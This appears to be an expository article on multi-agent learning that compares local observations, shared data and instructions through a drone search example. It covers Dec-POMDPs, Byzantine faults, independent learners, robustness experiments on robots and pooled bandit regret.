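# Local versus shared information in multi-agent learning

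## What agents can learn from: own observations, shared data and instructions

Multi-agent learning is the study of how several decision-makers in the same environment improve at their task with experience. These agents may be robots in a warehouse, cars on a road or programs built on language models. Each can learn from its own observations, from data its teammates share, and from instructions given by a person or a planner. Researchers disagree about how much a team should rely on each source, and much of the disagreement depends on a few technical distinctions. A small search problem is enough to introduce them.

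### A search with four drones

Four drones start at the corners of a square area of 50 by 50 cells and search for a lost hiker who does not move. Each drone sees only the 5-by-5 patch of cells around it, moves one cell at a time, and has 200 moves. *The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) uses these dimensions for a simulated search by four agents. On a straight course a drone uncovers about five new cells per move, so alone it can inspect at most 1,000 of the 2,500 cells, or 40 per cent. Four drones have enough moves to inspect 4,000 cells, more than the whole area, but they can still miss parts of it if they keep flying over the same ground. In the simulation the team succeeds only when two, three or all four agents reach the target, depending on the setting, so a drone that finds the hiker but does not tell the others has not completed the search.

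Each drone is an agent. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) describes what an agent does as a loop. The agent holds an internal state, and a rule called the policy turns that state into an action. The environment then returns an observation, and the agent updates its state. A reward is a number that scores how well things are going. The observation history is the record of everything the drone has seen since take-off, usually together with everything it has done.

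Few drones would work from the raw record. A common shortcut is to boil it down to a belief, a map that gives each cell a probability of holding the hiker. In the search model of Abdelnaby and Leahy (2026), in *Entropy-Gated Belief Coordination for Decentralized Multi-Agent Search Under Intermittent Communication*, a drone at cell x that gets reading z updates its belief b in every cell s by Bayes' rule:

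$$b_{t+1}(s) \propto P(z_t \mid s, x_t)\, b_t(s)$$

Each drone's sensor reports a target in 10 per cent of empty cells and misses a real one 20 per cent of the time. Before the search, every cell has a 1 in 2,500 (0.04 per cent) chance of containing a target. One detection multiplies the odds for that cell by eight (0.8 divided by 0.1), which raises the probability to about 0.3 per cent. A second detection raises it to about 2.5 per cent. A single detection is therefore weak evidence, and a drone needs several before it should commit itself.

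The word "learning" covers two things here. During a flight, a drone updates its belief about where a particular hiker is. Over many flights, a learning algorithm updates the policy, and the drone gets better at searching for hikers in general. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, use "learning algorithm" only for the process that updates a policy from data, and treat data collection separately. This separation is useful because the same algorithm can run on data from a drone's own flights or from another drone's.

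The standard model of the whole team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, present as a generalisation of the one-agent case. In words: several agents act at once, each sees only part of the world, the next state depends on what all of them do, and they share one reward. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from nine ingredients, which fit on one line:

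$$M = (I, S, A, Z, T, O, R, H, \gamma)$$

Here I is the set of agents (the four drones) and S is the set of true states (the positions of the drones and the hiker). A lists the moves open to each drone, and Z lists what each drone can observe. T gives the probability of each next state, and O gives the probability of each observation. R is the team's reward, H is the number of steps, and γ discounts later rewards. A solution is a set of local policies, πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), each giving the probability that drone i takes action aᵢ after its own history hᵢ. Most of the difficulty arises because each policy uses only its own drone's history, so drone 2 has to choose its move without the histories of drones 1, 3 and 4. If the drones exchange messages, the policy becomes πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ, m₋ᵢ), where m₋ᵢ is what the others have sent. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) uses the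 same form with slightly different symbols.

Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm can find the best local policies for every such team in time polynomial in the size of the problem, even with two agents, and that the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. Their proof uses a task in which each of two agents is told one position on a grid and must name a tile to go there, without seeing the other's position. The team loses a point unless the two tiles could belong to one consistent pattern. To be sure of avoiding the penalty, the agents must agree in advance on an entire pattern that covers every pair of positions that might come up.

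Amato reports the general result that if communication is instantaneous, free and noiseless, agents can do no better than share all their observations at every step, which in effect makes the team a single agent. The disputes over sharing all arise from these conditions, because real messages use bandwidth, arrive late or not at all, and are sometimes false.

### Facts, reports and orders

Local information is what an agent gets from its own sensors, actions and rewards, such as a bright jacket that a drone's camera picks up in the north-east corner. Shared information is the observations, summaries, models or recommendations that an agent receives from others or from a common store, such as a teammate's radio message that the south-west is empty. An instruction comes from an operator, a planner or a lead agent and specifies what to do rather than what is true, such as an order to search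 the river bank.

A drone can check a report that the hiker is by the river by flying over to see whether it is true. An order to search the river isn't true or false, but it may be a bad order because the operator trusted a bad report, or a good one for reasons the drone can't see, such as a ground party already covering the hills. The drone can obey the order without changing any number on its belief map.

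Some designs reward agents for following instructions. In Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies, one of several manager-and-worker systems that Amato reviews, a manager picks subgoals from a hand-made list and each worker is rewarded for reaching the subgoal it received. The manager and workers then have different reward functions, so the problem is no longer a Dec-POMDP. Amato also points out that the manager in such systems needs information about the other agents during the mission. Because the manager's instructions depend on reports from the workers, a team that relies on instructions still faces the problems of shared information.

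Recommendations can be hard to distinguish from instructions. "I would go north" from a teammate counts as shared information because the receiving drone may weigh it against its own evidence, whereas the same words from the operator are probably an order. The distinction is even less clear in teams of language models. Amato describes work that treats such a team as a Dec-POMDP, in which an agent's observation is its prompt, its action is the complete response it generates, the horizon is the limit on turns, and all agents share one reward. A teammate's finding, its advice and a command can then all arrive as text in the same prompt, and keeping them apart depends on how the designers label the text and how the model responds to the label.

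### What agents share, and when

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an early study of simulated hunters chasing prey, Tan (1993) distinguished three things that agents can share: what they currently sense, whole episodes of experience, and learned policies. Later systems add summaries and advice. The table sorts these forms of sharing by when they happen.

| Form | Before the mission | During the mission |
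|---|---|---|
| Raw samples | Recorded flights from all four drones | "Row 12, column 40: nothing, step 31" |
| Summaries | A map of where earlier lost hikers turned up | The five cells a drone rates most likely |
| Model parameters | One search policy trained on everyone's flights | A policy update sent to drones in the air |
| Recommendations | An expert pilot's preferred move at each point of a recorded flight | "Take the east bank next" |

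Raw samples take the most bandwidth, but they let the receiver do its own analysis and count each reading once. Sharing samples of recorded experience for others to learn from is called experience sharing. A summary takes less bandwidth. The agents of Farr and colleagues send nothing, their single best guess, or their five most probable cells with the probabilities attached. The guess or list comes with a number for how spread out the sender's belief is. A summary omits the readings behind it, so a receiver can count the same reading twice. If two teammates both favour a cell because they heard of the same detection, a drone that treats their summaries as separate evidence multiplies the odds by eight twice instead of once. It arrives at a probability of 2.5 per cent, when the single detection supports 0.3 per cent.

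Parameters are the numbers inside a trained policy, and an agent that receives them gains a skill without having to relearn it. Tan noted that agents have to be alike to use each other's policies, whereas unlike agents can learn from each other's episodes as long as they can interpret them. For example, a drone with a wide-angle camera can learn from a flight by one with a narrow camera but cannot simply take over its policy. Parameters are also the hardest form of shared information to check, because a number inside a neural network, unlike a reading, does not refer to a cell that somebody can revisit.

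Recommendations include suggested moves, announced intentions and estimates of how good an action would be. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that shared observations help an agent understand the state of the environment, while shared intentions and value estimates help it predict what its teammates will do. Intentions and value estimates may therefore be useful to a drone even when it has a perfect view of the ground. Drones can broadcast to everyone, message only fixed or nearby neighbours, or choose recipients for each message. Broadcasting leaves each drone with more to process as the team grows.

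A team can share information during training, during the mission, or both. Under centralised training with decentralised execution, drones learn in a simulator with access to the whole team's data, then act on their own observations alone. A looser version also lets agents communicate during the mission. In *Learning Efficient Communication Protocols for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), central training fixes every parameter before the mission, and the agents then act on their own observations and the messages they exchange.

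Agents can also do the reverse, learning from local information but using shared information to act. In independent learning, each agent learns from its own experience and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Amato describes Reinforced Inter-Agent Learning, which in its basic form works this way but gives each agent the others' latest messages as input when it chooses an action. *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two expressions for a decentralised policy, one with incoming messages and one without.

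The term "decentralised" is a poor guide to where a team's information comes from. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling for Multi-Drone Search and Rescue* (Gagnon Souleiman and Beltrame, 2026) describes a search with no coordinator, in which each drone keeps its own copy of the belief map and picks its own next cell. Nearly all the information is shared, however. Every drone starts from the same terrain map, built from records of how lost people behave, and the drones share their observations after each leg of the flight. Because near-identical maps would tend to send the drones to the same places, the design penalises a drone for planning a path within 300 metres of a teammate.

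When agents share information also determines what can harm the team. Jamming the radio harms drones that act on messages, but not those that only trained together. Poisoned training data instead harms the drones that trained together, and radio silence during the mission does not prevent this. If all four drones use the same policy, and that policy fails to detect hikers under trees, all four will miss them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a shared cause produces the same fault in many agents at once.

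### Robustness, coordination and vulnerability

Claims that one way of learning is "better" often run together three properties that need separate tests. Robustness is how well performance holds up when agents, links or data fail or the environment changes. To measure it, ground one drone, cut the radio for fifty moves or shift the search to new terrain, and see how far the success rate falls. Coordination is how well the agents' actions fit together, which shows in how much ground they search twice and how many of them reach the hiker in time. Vulnerability to corrupted information is how far false or outdated input can push the team off course. Plant one false sighting and count the moves it wastes. (The speed of learning has its own yardstick, regret, which is the reward lost over a period of learning compared with always taking the best action.)

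A team without radios easily passes two of these tests because it has no links to lose and no messages to falsify, but it may spend half its moves on ground that a teammate has already covered. A team that merges every report could divide the area perfectly, but a single false sighting could then mislead every member.

Agreement is especially easy to mistake for success. Farr and colleagues warn that the usual coordination measures, such as the statistical distance between the agents' beliefs, cannot show whether those beliefs are true. If all four drones hold the same probability map, with 90 per cent on the same empty cell, the distance between their beliefs is zero. Abdelnaby and Leahy instead measure the average probability that the agents give to the target's actual cell, which is at most 10 per cent for this team. Calculating that average requires knowing where the hiker is, so it can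 be used in a simulator but not during a real search.

Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that robustness to ordinary faults gives little assurance that a system can withstand an intelligent opponent. Spare drones and local replanning can handle sensor noise, lost packets and single breakdowns because these faults are mostly independent of one another. An opponent can instead introduce small, plausible distortions when drones hand over tasks or replan. Coordination can then fail even though no component is faulty. For example, two drones may each assume that the other is searching a ravine, so neither searches it. Their position paper shows that a system can be robust to ordinary faults and still vulnerable to an opponent, but it does not establish how often this happens.

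### Kinds of bad information

Corrupted information is false or out of date because of a fault, a delay or deliberate tampering. Noise, the random error of a working sensor, barely counts as corruption, because the drone's designers know the error rates, the update rule above allows for them, and the errors average out over further readings.

Stale data was correct when it was sent but may no longer be. In Abdelnaby and Leahy's model, drones make contact at random intervals, and their maps diverge between contacts. Trusting a belief less as it ages can help with staleness but not with error. Abdelnaby and Leahy point out that fading a map by age cannot separate a correct peak from a false one, because both can be equally sharp.

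Extra readings from a faulty sensor can make matters worse. If a scratched lens makes every pale rock look like a jacket, each new look at the same rock multiplies the odds by eight again, and the drone becomes more confident in its mistake. A second drone with a clean lens would reveal the error. But if the fault is in image software that all four drones run, the second drone would make the same mistake.

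When a link is tampered with, the sender works properly and its reading is correct, but an attacker alters, delays or blocks the message on the way. A digital signature lets the receiver detect an alteration, but it cannot restore a message that never arrived. An incorrect reading, such as one from a camera with a scratched lens, can also carry a valid signature.

The worst case is a Byzantine agent, a team member that may send anything, including different lies to different recipients. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease compared faulty computer components to generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them spread confusion. Usage has varied a little since then. *Resilient consensus for multi-agent systems subject to differential privacy requirements* (2018) instead uses "malicious" for an agent that breaks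 the rules but sends every neighbour the same value. In *Event-Triggered Resilient Consensus of Networked Euler-Lagrange Systems Under Byzantine Attacks* (2025), Byzantine agents may also collude under the direction of attackers who are assumed to know everything. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to language-model agents whose prompts direct them to stop the others from agreeing.

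An agent that tells different lies to different listeners does more damage than one that tells everyone the same lie. Suppose drone A tells B to meet in the north and C to meet in the south. When B and C compare notes, B hears from C that A said south, and cannot tell whether A lied to one of them or C is lying about A. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that with ordinary messages, a group needs at least 3n + 1 members to withstand n such liars, so it takes four drones to withstand one. With digital signatures, 2n + 1 members are enough, because C can show B exactly what A signed.

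These theorems guarantee that the honest drones will agree, but not that they will be right about where the hiker is. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes a limit that no protocol removes: an agent that misstates its own starting value and then follows every rule affects the result without being detected. If only drone A has flown over the north-west corner and A reports it empty, the others cannot check the report until one of them goes to look. The guarantees also hold only up to a fixed number of bad members. A software fault shared by three of the four drones exceeds that number, even if none of them is malicious.

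### Where the positions divide

There are serious arguments for having agents learn from their own observations, for pooling what they learn, and for having them follow instructions from outside the team. These arguments conflict on four questions.

1. Does coordination need sharing? Drones might split up the area by watching one another, or by settling on sectors before take-off, and never send a message.
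2. Does communication make beliefs more accurate, or only more alike? The danger is herding, in which agents converge on one belief because they repeat each other's, whether or not it is true.
3. How much harm does corrupted information do? A false sighting might cost the team a dozen moves or the whole search.
4. Can agents filter it out? Robust aggregation combines reports in a way that limits how far a few false ones can move the result. The difficulty is that when one drone finally does see the hiker, its report is also a lone voice that disagrees with all the others.

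## The case for learning from one's own observations

The simplest way to train a team is to let every member learn as if it were alone. In a team of drones, for example, each drone records what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, and an ordinary single-agent algorithm improves its policy from that record. The drone needs no radio, shared map or planner. Supporters say this saves equipment and also protects the drone, which accepts no messages and so cannot be misled by false ones.

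### How an independent learner learns

One of the earliest methods is independent Q-learning. As Amato sets it out, agent i keeps a table of values Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), with one entry for each of its own histories hᵢ and actions aᵢ. An entry estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action at that point and the best-looking actions afterwards. At each step the agent usually takes the action with the highest value, and now and then a random one so that it keeps exploring. It receives a reward r and a new observation, which extends its history to h′ᵢ, and then it corrects the entry it has just used:

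$$Q_i^{\text{new}}(h_i,a_i) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_i^{\text{old}}(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{b}\, Q_i^{\text{old}}(h'_i,b)\right)$$

The new value is a weighted average of the old value and what the agent now expects, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next action b that looks best. The learning rate α is the weight on this new expectation. Suppose two drones each make one last choice, to search the north half or the south half, so there is no later reward to add. The team earns 10 if they pick different halves and 2 if they pick the same one. Drone 1's table gives north a value of 3.6. It goes north, drone 2 happens to go south, and the reward is 10. With α at 0.25, the value for north moves a quarter of the way from 3.6 to 10, to 5.2.

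The formula leaves out drone 2, even though the reward depended on what drone 2 did. Amato shows that the table ends up averaging over whatever the teammates did while the agent was learning. If drone 2 goes north on 80 per cent of flights, the correct average for drone 1 going north is 3.6. If drone 2 then learns to go north on only 20 per cent of flights, the correct average becomes 8.4. Drone 1 sees the same ground and has the same choice, but its old average is now wrong. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary. According to Maisonhaute and colleagues, the effect grows as agents know less about each other's policies, so it affects purely local learners most.

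If the teammates stop learning, they become a fixed part of the environment and the difficulty disappears. When all the agents learn at once, Q-learning loses the convergence guarantee it has for a single agent, and Amato describes it as an open question which assumptions would restore one. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, are guaranteed to converge to a local optimum, a set of policies that no small change improves. But this guarantee assumes some coordination, since all the agents must run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same episodes.

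Hysteretic Q-learning reduces the effect of teammates' experiments on what an agent learns. It uses a larger learning rate when a result is better than the agent's estimate than when it is worse, because a bad result may come from a teammate's experiment rather than the agent's own choice. The agent can't tell which caused it, though, so it will tend to overrate risky actions in environments where results depend heavily on chance.

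### From hunters on a grid to independent PPO

In Tan's 1993 study, each hunter used Q-learning to learn from its own observations, seeing only the nearest prey within a limited field of view. After training, these hunters caught prey much faster than hunters that moved at random. Tan used them as the benchmark for testing whether sharing information helped.

Neural networks at first made the shifting environment more troublesome. Deep Q-learning trains on a store of past experience, and when each agent draws different episodes from its own store, the agents no longer learn from the same events. Amato recounts that early multi-agent versions worked better with the store switched off. A method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) avoids the store and limits how much a policy can gain from changing in one round of updates. In independent PPO, each agent has its own policy and its own estimate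 of future reward. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) gives the quantity that agent i maximises:

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_i \hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)\right]$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and Âᵢ is the agent's own estimate of how much better the action turned out than usual. When ε is 0.2, a good action gets no further credit once its probability has risen by a fifth, for example from 50 to 60 per cent.

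Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested independent PPO on a standard set of computer-game battles. With little tuning, it matched or outperformed leading methods that estimate one value for the whole team. They suggest that independent PPO withstands some forms of non-stationarity. PPO's clipping may explain this, because it discourages large policy changes, and teammates that change slowly give each agent a slowly changing environment.

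Independent learning has remained competitive. In three scenarios of *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, independent PPO beat the version whose value estimate uses information from the whole battlefield during training, and both did well in most of the others. In *Embodiment-Induced Coordination Regimes in Tabular Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, Atif, Haji and colleagues (2026) used tables to rule out neural-network effects. They trained predators and prey on an 8-by-8 grid for 40,000 episodes, with ten random seeds per setting. When both sides moved at the same speed, hunts were shortest when both sides learned independently. Every learner saw the entire grid, so this result is about separate learning, not local views. The central learner also had to choose each agent's move by averaging its joint-action values over the other agents' possible actions, which probably wasted some of the coordination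 it had learned.

Much of the advantage comes from giving each learner a smaller problem. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ten agents have five actions each, so a central learner faces 9,765,625 joint actions, while each independent learner compares five. *MUSIC* (2026) trains two simulated, muscle-driven hands to play a keyboard. Separate controllers learned faster and performed better by the end of training than one controller for both hands with the same observations. But this required specifying which hand should press which key. Without that assignment, one hand could raise its own reward by staying away from the keys, and the single controller did better.

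Some of these results come from agents that are not fully independent. Amato points out that the standard implementations of independent PPO, including those behind its most impressive scores, have all agents share one set of network parameters during training, so the agents learn from pooled experience. Fully separate versions can still perform well. The savings from decentralization also come with a loss in performance. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) defines this "price" as the share of the best central controller's performance that a team loses by deciding separately, and attributes part of it to failures of coordination.

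### The containment argument

Supporters also argue that learning from local observations limits the damage from failures, as well as speeding up learning. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026) makes this argument for power grids, traffic and similar systems. If a central controller breaks down or an attacker captures it, the whole system may collapse. But when traffic signals each rely on the traffic they see, the neighbours of a failed signal can keep working and learning.

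The signals in that example may still exchange some data with their neighbours, but agents that use only their own sensors exchange none. A fault in one agent can then affect another only through the physical world. If drone 1 mistakes a rock for a hiker, it wastes its own moves while the other three keep searching. If drone 1 crashes, the others still have enough moves to search 3,000 cells, more than the 2,500 in the area. Each drone also acts on what it senses now, without waiting for a report that may be out of date.

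This argument is based on the system's design, which has the obvious drawback that the barrier blocks true reports as well as false ones. How much protection it provides has to be measured by experiment.

### A robot with a disabled arm

In *Less Is More*, Zhao, Rantala and colleagues (2023) compared one controller that sees the full state with separate agents that each see only part of it. They revised the paper in 2025 under the title *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning*.

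They first show that splitting a controller into separate agents changes little by itself. If every agent sees the full state, and the central controller chooses each part's action independently given that state, the direction in which training adjusts the central policy is the sum of the directions for the separate agents. A larger difference can arise when each agent sees only part of the state.

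Agents that interact weakly lose little by learning only from their own observations. In the class of problems that Zhao and colleagues describe, the state divides into local parts, each agent's contribution to the reward depends only on its own local state and action, and an improvement in one contribution never reduces the team's total. Drones that search separate sectors nearly meet these conditions.

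They also prove a limit on how far a disturbance can spread. Take a network of agents in which each one's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, and each acts on local information. Now change the starting states and actions of agents more than κ links away from agent i. The effects travel one link per step, so nothing changes for agent i during the first κ steps. If rewards lie between zero and r̄, the agent's expected total reward can change by at most

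$$\frac{\bar{r}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

The largest possible total is r̄/(1 − γ), so the change is at most a fraction γ^(κ+1) of it. With γ at 0.9, that is 11 per cent for a disturbance more than 20 links away, but 73 per cent for one more than two links away. The guarantee is therefore useful for large, sparse teams but very weak for small ones. It also applies to any policies the agents already have, good or bad.

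Zhao and colleagues varied how much each agent could see in two simulated tasks. In one, eight agents spread out to cover eight landmarks, and each could observe from two to eight nearby agents. In the other, at least two pursuers must close in on each evader, and each pursuer saw a square 7, 10 or 14 cells wide. Over five random seeds per setting, the different views gave similar results. These tests show that a narrow view is enough for acting, but because the training method used the global state to estimate future reward, they don't show whether it is also enough for learning.

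In the main experiment, a robot arm on a wheeled base had to bring its tip to a target. Zhao and colleagues trained three policies in a simulator, then ran them on the real robot with three targets that together required the base to drive forwards, reverse and turn.

| Condition on the real robot | One controller, full view | Base and arm as two agents, full view | Base and arm as two agents, local views |
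|---|---|---|---|
| Everything working | Closest to the target | Slightly behind | Near-optimal |
| Arm disabled | Fairly stable | Diverged in all three trials | Closest to the target |
| Arm disabled, starting position disturbed | Failed to converge in some trials | Did not converge | Converged |

They then repeated the tests in a different simulator, ten times for each target, moving the target at random within a half-metre cube. All three policies reached the targets when everything worked. With the arm disabled, the two full-view agents consistently diverged, the single controller had some success, and the local-view agents did best. When the starting position was also disturbed, only the local-view agents succeeded consistently.

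That makes 30 simulated runs for each policy and condition, compared with three on the real robot. Zhao and colleagues plot the distances without tabulating them, so the ranking is much clearer than the size of the gaps. The two full-view agents did worst, so the robustness came from the narrow view, not from dividing the controller. The researchers suspect that two networks reading the full state need more training data, in which case longer training might have closed part of the gap. The theorem is little help here because the base and the arm are immediate neighbours. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which robots the finding applies to and have no principled way to decide what each agent should observe.

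### Later tests with drones and a crawler

Other robots have shown the same pattern. *Decentralized Motor Skill Learning for Complex Robotic Systems* (2023) found that local motor errors disturbed a decentralised policy less than a central one. In the closest replication, *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues, 2025), three real 0.6 kg drones carried a 1.4 kg load on one-metre cables. Each drone's policy used its own state, the load's position and orientation, and the target, with no information about the other drones.

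In normal flight, the local policy performed slightly worse than the best central controller, taking 8.4 seconds to bring the load to its target compared with 6.8. But it computed each action in only 6 milliseconds on a small onboard computer, while the central controller took 78 milliseconds, rising to 267 with six drones.

Zeng and colleagues then replaced one drone's policy with a different controller, which they ordered to pull the load out of place and later to push it inwards. The other two drones compensated. The load's average position error was 0.28 metres with the local policy, against 0.42 with a learned policy that also took in the states of all the drones. They also switched one drone off in flight, so that it hung beneath the load. When they ordered the load to move, the error was 0.67 metres with the local policy and 1.50 with the full-view policy. They explain that the local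 policy doesn't depend on the other drones' states, so a faulty drone doesn't give it inputs unlike those it trained on.

A full-view policy could in principle learn to ignore the inputs it doesn't need, so when it performs worse than a local one, the likely cause is its training. Neither Zhao nor Zeng reports a full-view policy trained with simulated breakdowns. Their experiments show that a narrow view gives some robustness without such training, but not whether a local policy would still outperform a full-view policy trained that way.

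A simulated crawler gave the opposite result. Gagliardi and Seminara (2025), in *Learning to crawl*, modelled a row of suckers joined by springs, through which a wave of contraction passes. In the distributed version, every sucker is an independent Q-learner that senses only whether the springs beside it are compressed and decides whether to grip the ground. The reward is the speed of the whole body. With 12 suckers, a crawler with one central controller was about 17 per cent faster than one with independent learners. When one randomly chosen sucker at a time acted at random, the independent learners lost about 20 per cent of their speed and the centrally controlled crawler lost less than 10 per cent. When the head failed persistently, the independent learners lost 60 per cent and a crawler with two control centres lost less than 20 per cent. Beyond 15 suckers, training stopped converging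 for both the independent learners and the single controller, whose table had grown too large.

The drones and the crawler differ in what a local view contains. When a drone stops pulling, the load tilts, and the other drones can see the tilt and correct it without knowing its cause. A sucker in the middle of the crawler sees only two springs and can't tell that the head has failed. Zeng's drones are tightly coupled, well outside the weakly interacting problems for which Zhao and colleagues expect narrow views to be enough. They cope because every drone can see from the load how the team is doing. This suggests that containment works best when each agent can observe the result of the team's work as well as its own part in it.

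Zeng's drones also relied on shared information, although they exchanged no messages. A motion-capture system in the laboratory measured the load's position and sent it to each drone 100 times a second, so a fault in that system would affect all three drones at once. Training relied on sharing too, since the drones learned one common policy with the help of a value estimate based on complete information. When Zeng and colleagues replaced that estimate with one limited to local observations, performance was worse and collapsed towards the end of training.

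The reward can also depend on information that an agent does not observe itself. Independent Q-learning assumes that the learning algorithm receives the team's reward at every step. If a search counts as a success only when a second drone reaches the hiker, the first drone cannot work out its reward from its own camera. A simulator can supply the reward during training, but a drone that keeps learning in the field needs someone to send it that information.

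### Where an agent's own sensors fall short

A drone's own camera can also be wrong, and an isolated drone has nothing to check the camera against. If a scratched lens makes a pale rock look like a jacket, five looks at the rock raise the drone's estimate of the probability that a hiker is there from 0.04 per cent to 93 per cent, at the error rates used for the drone search. Five empty readings from a second drone with a clean lens would lower the estimate to 0.7 per cent, but an isolated drone never receives them. An opponent can also cause a false detection with a decoy, or shift a drone's estimate of its own position with a false satellite signal, without sending it a message.

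Teammates can also mislead an independent learner. Its value table averages over what they did during training, so a faulty or hostile teammate that behaves oddly for long enough changes what the others learn. Defenders of independent learning reply that a bad sensor's errors stay on one drone, and that a second, different sensor on the same drone can check the first without a radio. Both points are fair, but extra sensors add weight and cost, and a decoy that fools one drone's camera will probably fool the next drone that passes.

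Learning alone is also repetitive. Each of the four drones has to learn for itself that pale rocks look like jackets, and a team that pools its data gets more accurate estimates from the same number of flights. But in Tan's experiments, on tasks that one hunter could do alone, hunters that shared policies or episodes learned faster and ended at the same level as independent ones. The crawler is stronger evidence for learning alone. When all the suckers wrote to one shared table, training took about a third as many steps per episode, but the finished crawler was slower than one whose suckers had each learned separately. This is because suckers in different places work better with different policies. Repetition matters more when the agents must learn during the mission than when a simulator can easily provide the experience.

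The hardest limitation to answer is that an agent cannot see everything. Tan gave a hunter a scout that could not catch prey but reported what it saw. The hunter then caught prey in fewer steps, and the gain grew with the scout's range of vision. But poor information could do harm. When two hunters with the shortest range of vision scouted for each other, they did worse in training than hunters that shared nothing, because neither could keep the prey in sight long enough for the other to learn to catch up.

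Memory can make up for part of what an agent cannot see. Rogalski (2026), in *Fully Decentralized and Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Control on Networks*, trained agents to monitor a simulated network from a history of local observations, with a component that predicts the uncertainty at every node. Average uncertainty was 26.3 per cent lower than under a central control policy. Prediction works for things that change in regular ways, but drone 4 cannot use it to learn that drone 1 found the hiker a minute ago in the opposite corner.

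Agents that cannot communicate can recover some of the missing information by watching one another. In *MARLAS* (2022), robots that sampled an area together withstood a complete loss of communication because they could still sense where their neighbours were. When that sensing failed too, they performed worse than in any of the other conditions.

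## The case for pooling what agents learn

Agents that learn alone repeat each other's work, and pooling can reduce that repetition. If a drone needs fifty looks at pale rocks before it stops mistaking them for jackets, four drones learning separately need two hundred looks in total, when fifty shared looks could have been enough. For one simple kind of learning problem, mathematicians have calculated the size of this waste.

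### The √N gain

In a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, an agent repeatedly chooses among K options. Each option gives a random reward around a fixed average that the agent doesn't know. The agent has to try options to find out which are poor, and it earns less reward while doing so. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option.

For one agent over T rounds, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee grows in proportion to √(KT), as *Distributed Bandit Learning* (2019) sets out. N agents that learn alone lose N times as much between them. If they share every result at once, they can do no better than a single agent that plays NT rounds, and good algorithms come close to that. So, roughly:

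$$R_{\text{alone}} \approx N\sqrt{KT}, \qquad R_{\text{pooled}} \approx \sqrt{KNT}, \qquad \frac{R_{\text{alone}}}{R_{\text{pooled}}} \approx \sqrt{N}$$

With ten agents, five options and 10,000 rounds, each agent learning alone loses about √50,000, or 224, so the team loses about 2,236. If the agents pool what they learn, the team loses about √500,000, or 707. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, so the ratio between the two totals, about 3.2, is more informative than either one.

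The square root arises because the typical error in an average of n readings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ten times as much data therefore makes the estimates about 3.2 times as accurate, and agents with better estimates lose less on each choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average loss per choice here falls from 0.022 to 0.007. A lone agent would need 100,000 rounds instead of 10,000 to reach the lower figure. Pooling thus reduces regret by a factor of √N and the time needed to reach a given average loss by a factor of N.

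The √N figure describes the worst case, in which the best options are so close in value that the agents can barely tell them apart by the end. When the gaps are obvious, the saving is closer to N, because the team needs only one set of trials to identify the poor options, instead of one set per agent.

The result depends on strong assumptions. All the agents face the same options with the same average rewards, their reports are true, messages pass through a central server without delay, and the agents do not interfere with each other. The last assumption fails if, for example, four drones pool their data, all conclude that the river bank is the best place to search, and all fly there, wasting three flights. The √N gain therefore applies to learning about the world, not to dividing up the work.

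The timing of exchanges also matters. *Regret vs. Communication* (2015) describes a paradox in which adding rounds of communication can increase regret. Two agents that have just exchanged data hold the same counts, so they may both conclude that a doubtful option needs another 200 trials. If each runs all 200 before the next exchange, together they run 400 trials, when agents in constant contact would have needed only 200 between them.

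### Training together, acting alone

Robots and game-playing agents have far more than five options, and no formula predicts how much they will gain from pooling. The most popular method is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents share information in a simulator and stop sharing before the mission.

The usual version has two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is an agent's policy. The critic is a second network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, and training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that the critic rates highly. A local critic bases its estimate on one agent's history hᵢ and action aᵢ. A centralised critic uses the histories **h** and actions **a** of the whole team. Training then adjusts agent i's policy in one of these two directions:

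$$\text{local: } \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, Q_i(h_i,a_i)\right] \qquad \text{centralised: } \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\, Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a})\right]$$

In both cases, the policy πᵢ depends only on the agent's own history. Designers can therefore discard the critic after training, and the drone flies using only its own camera.

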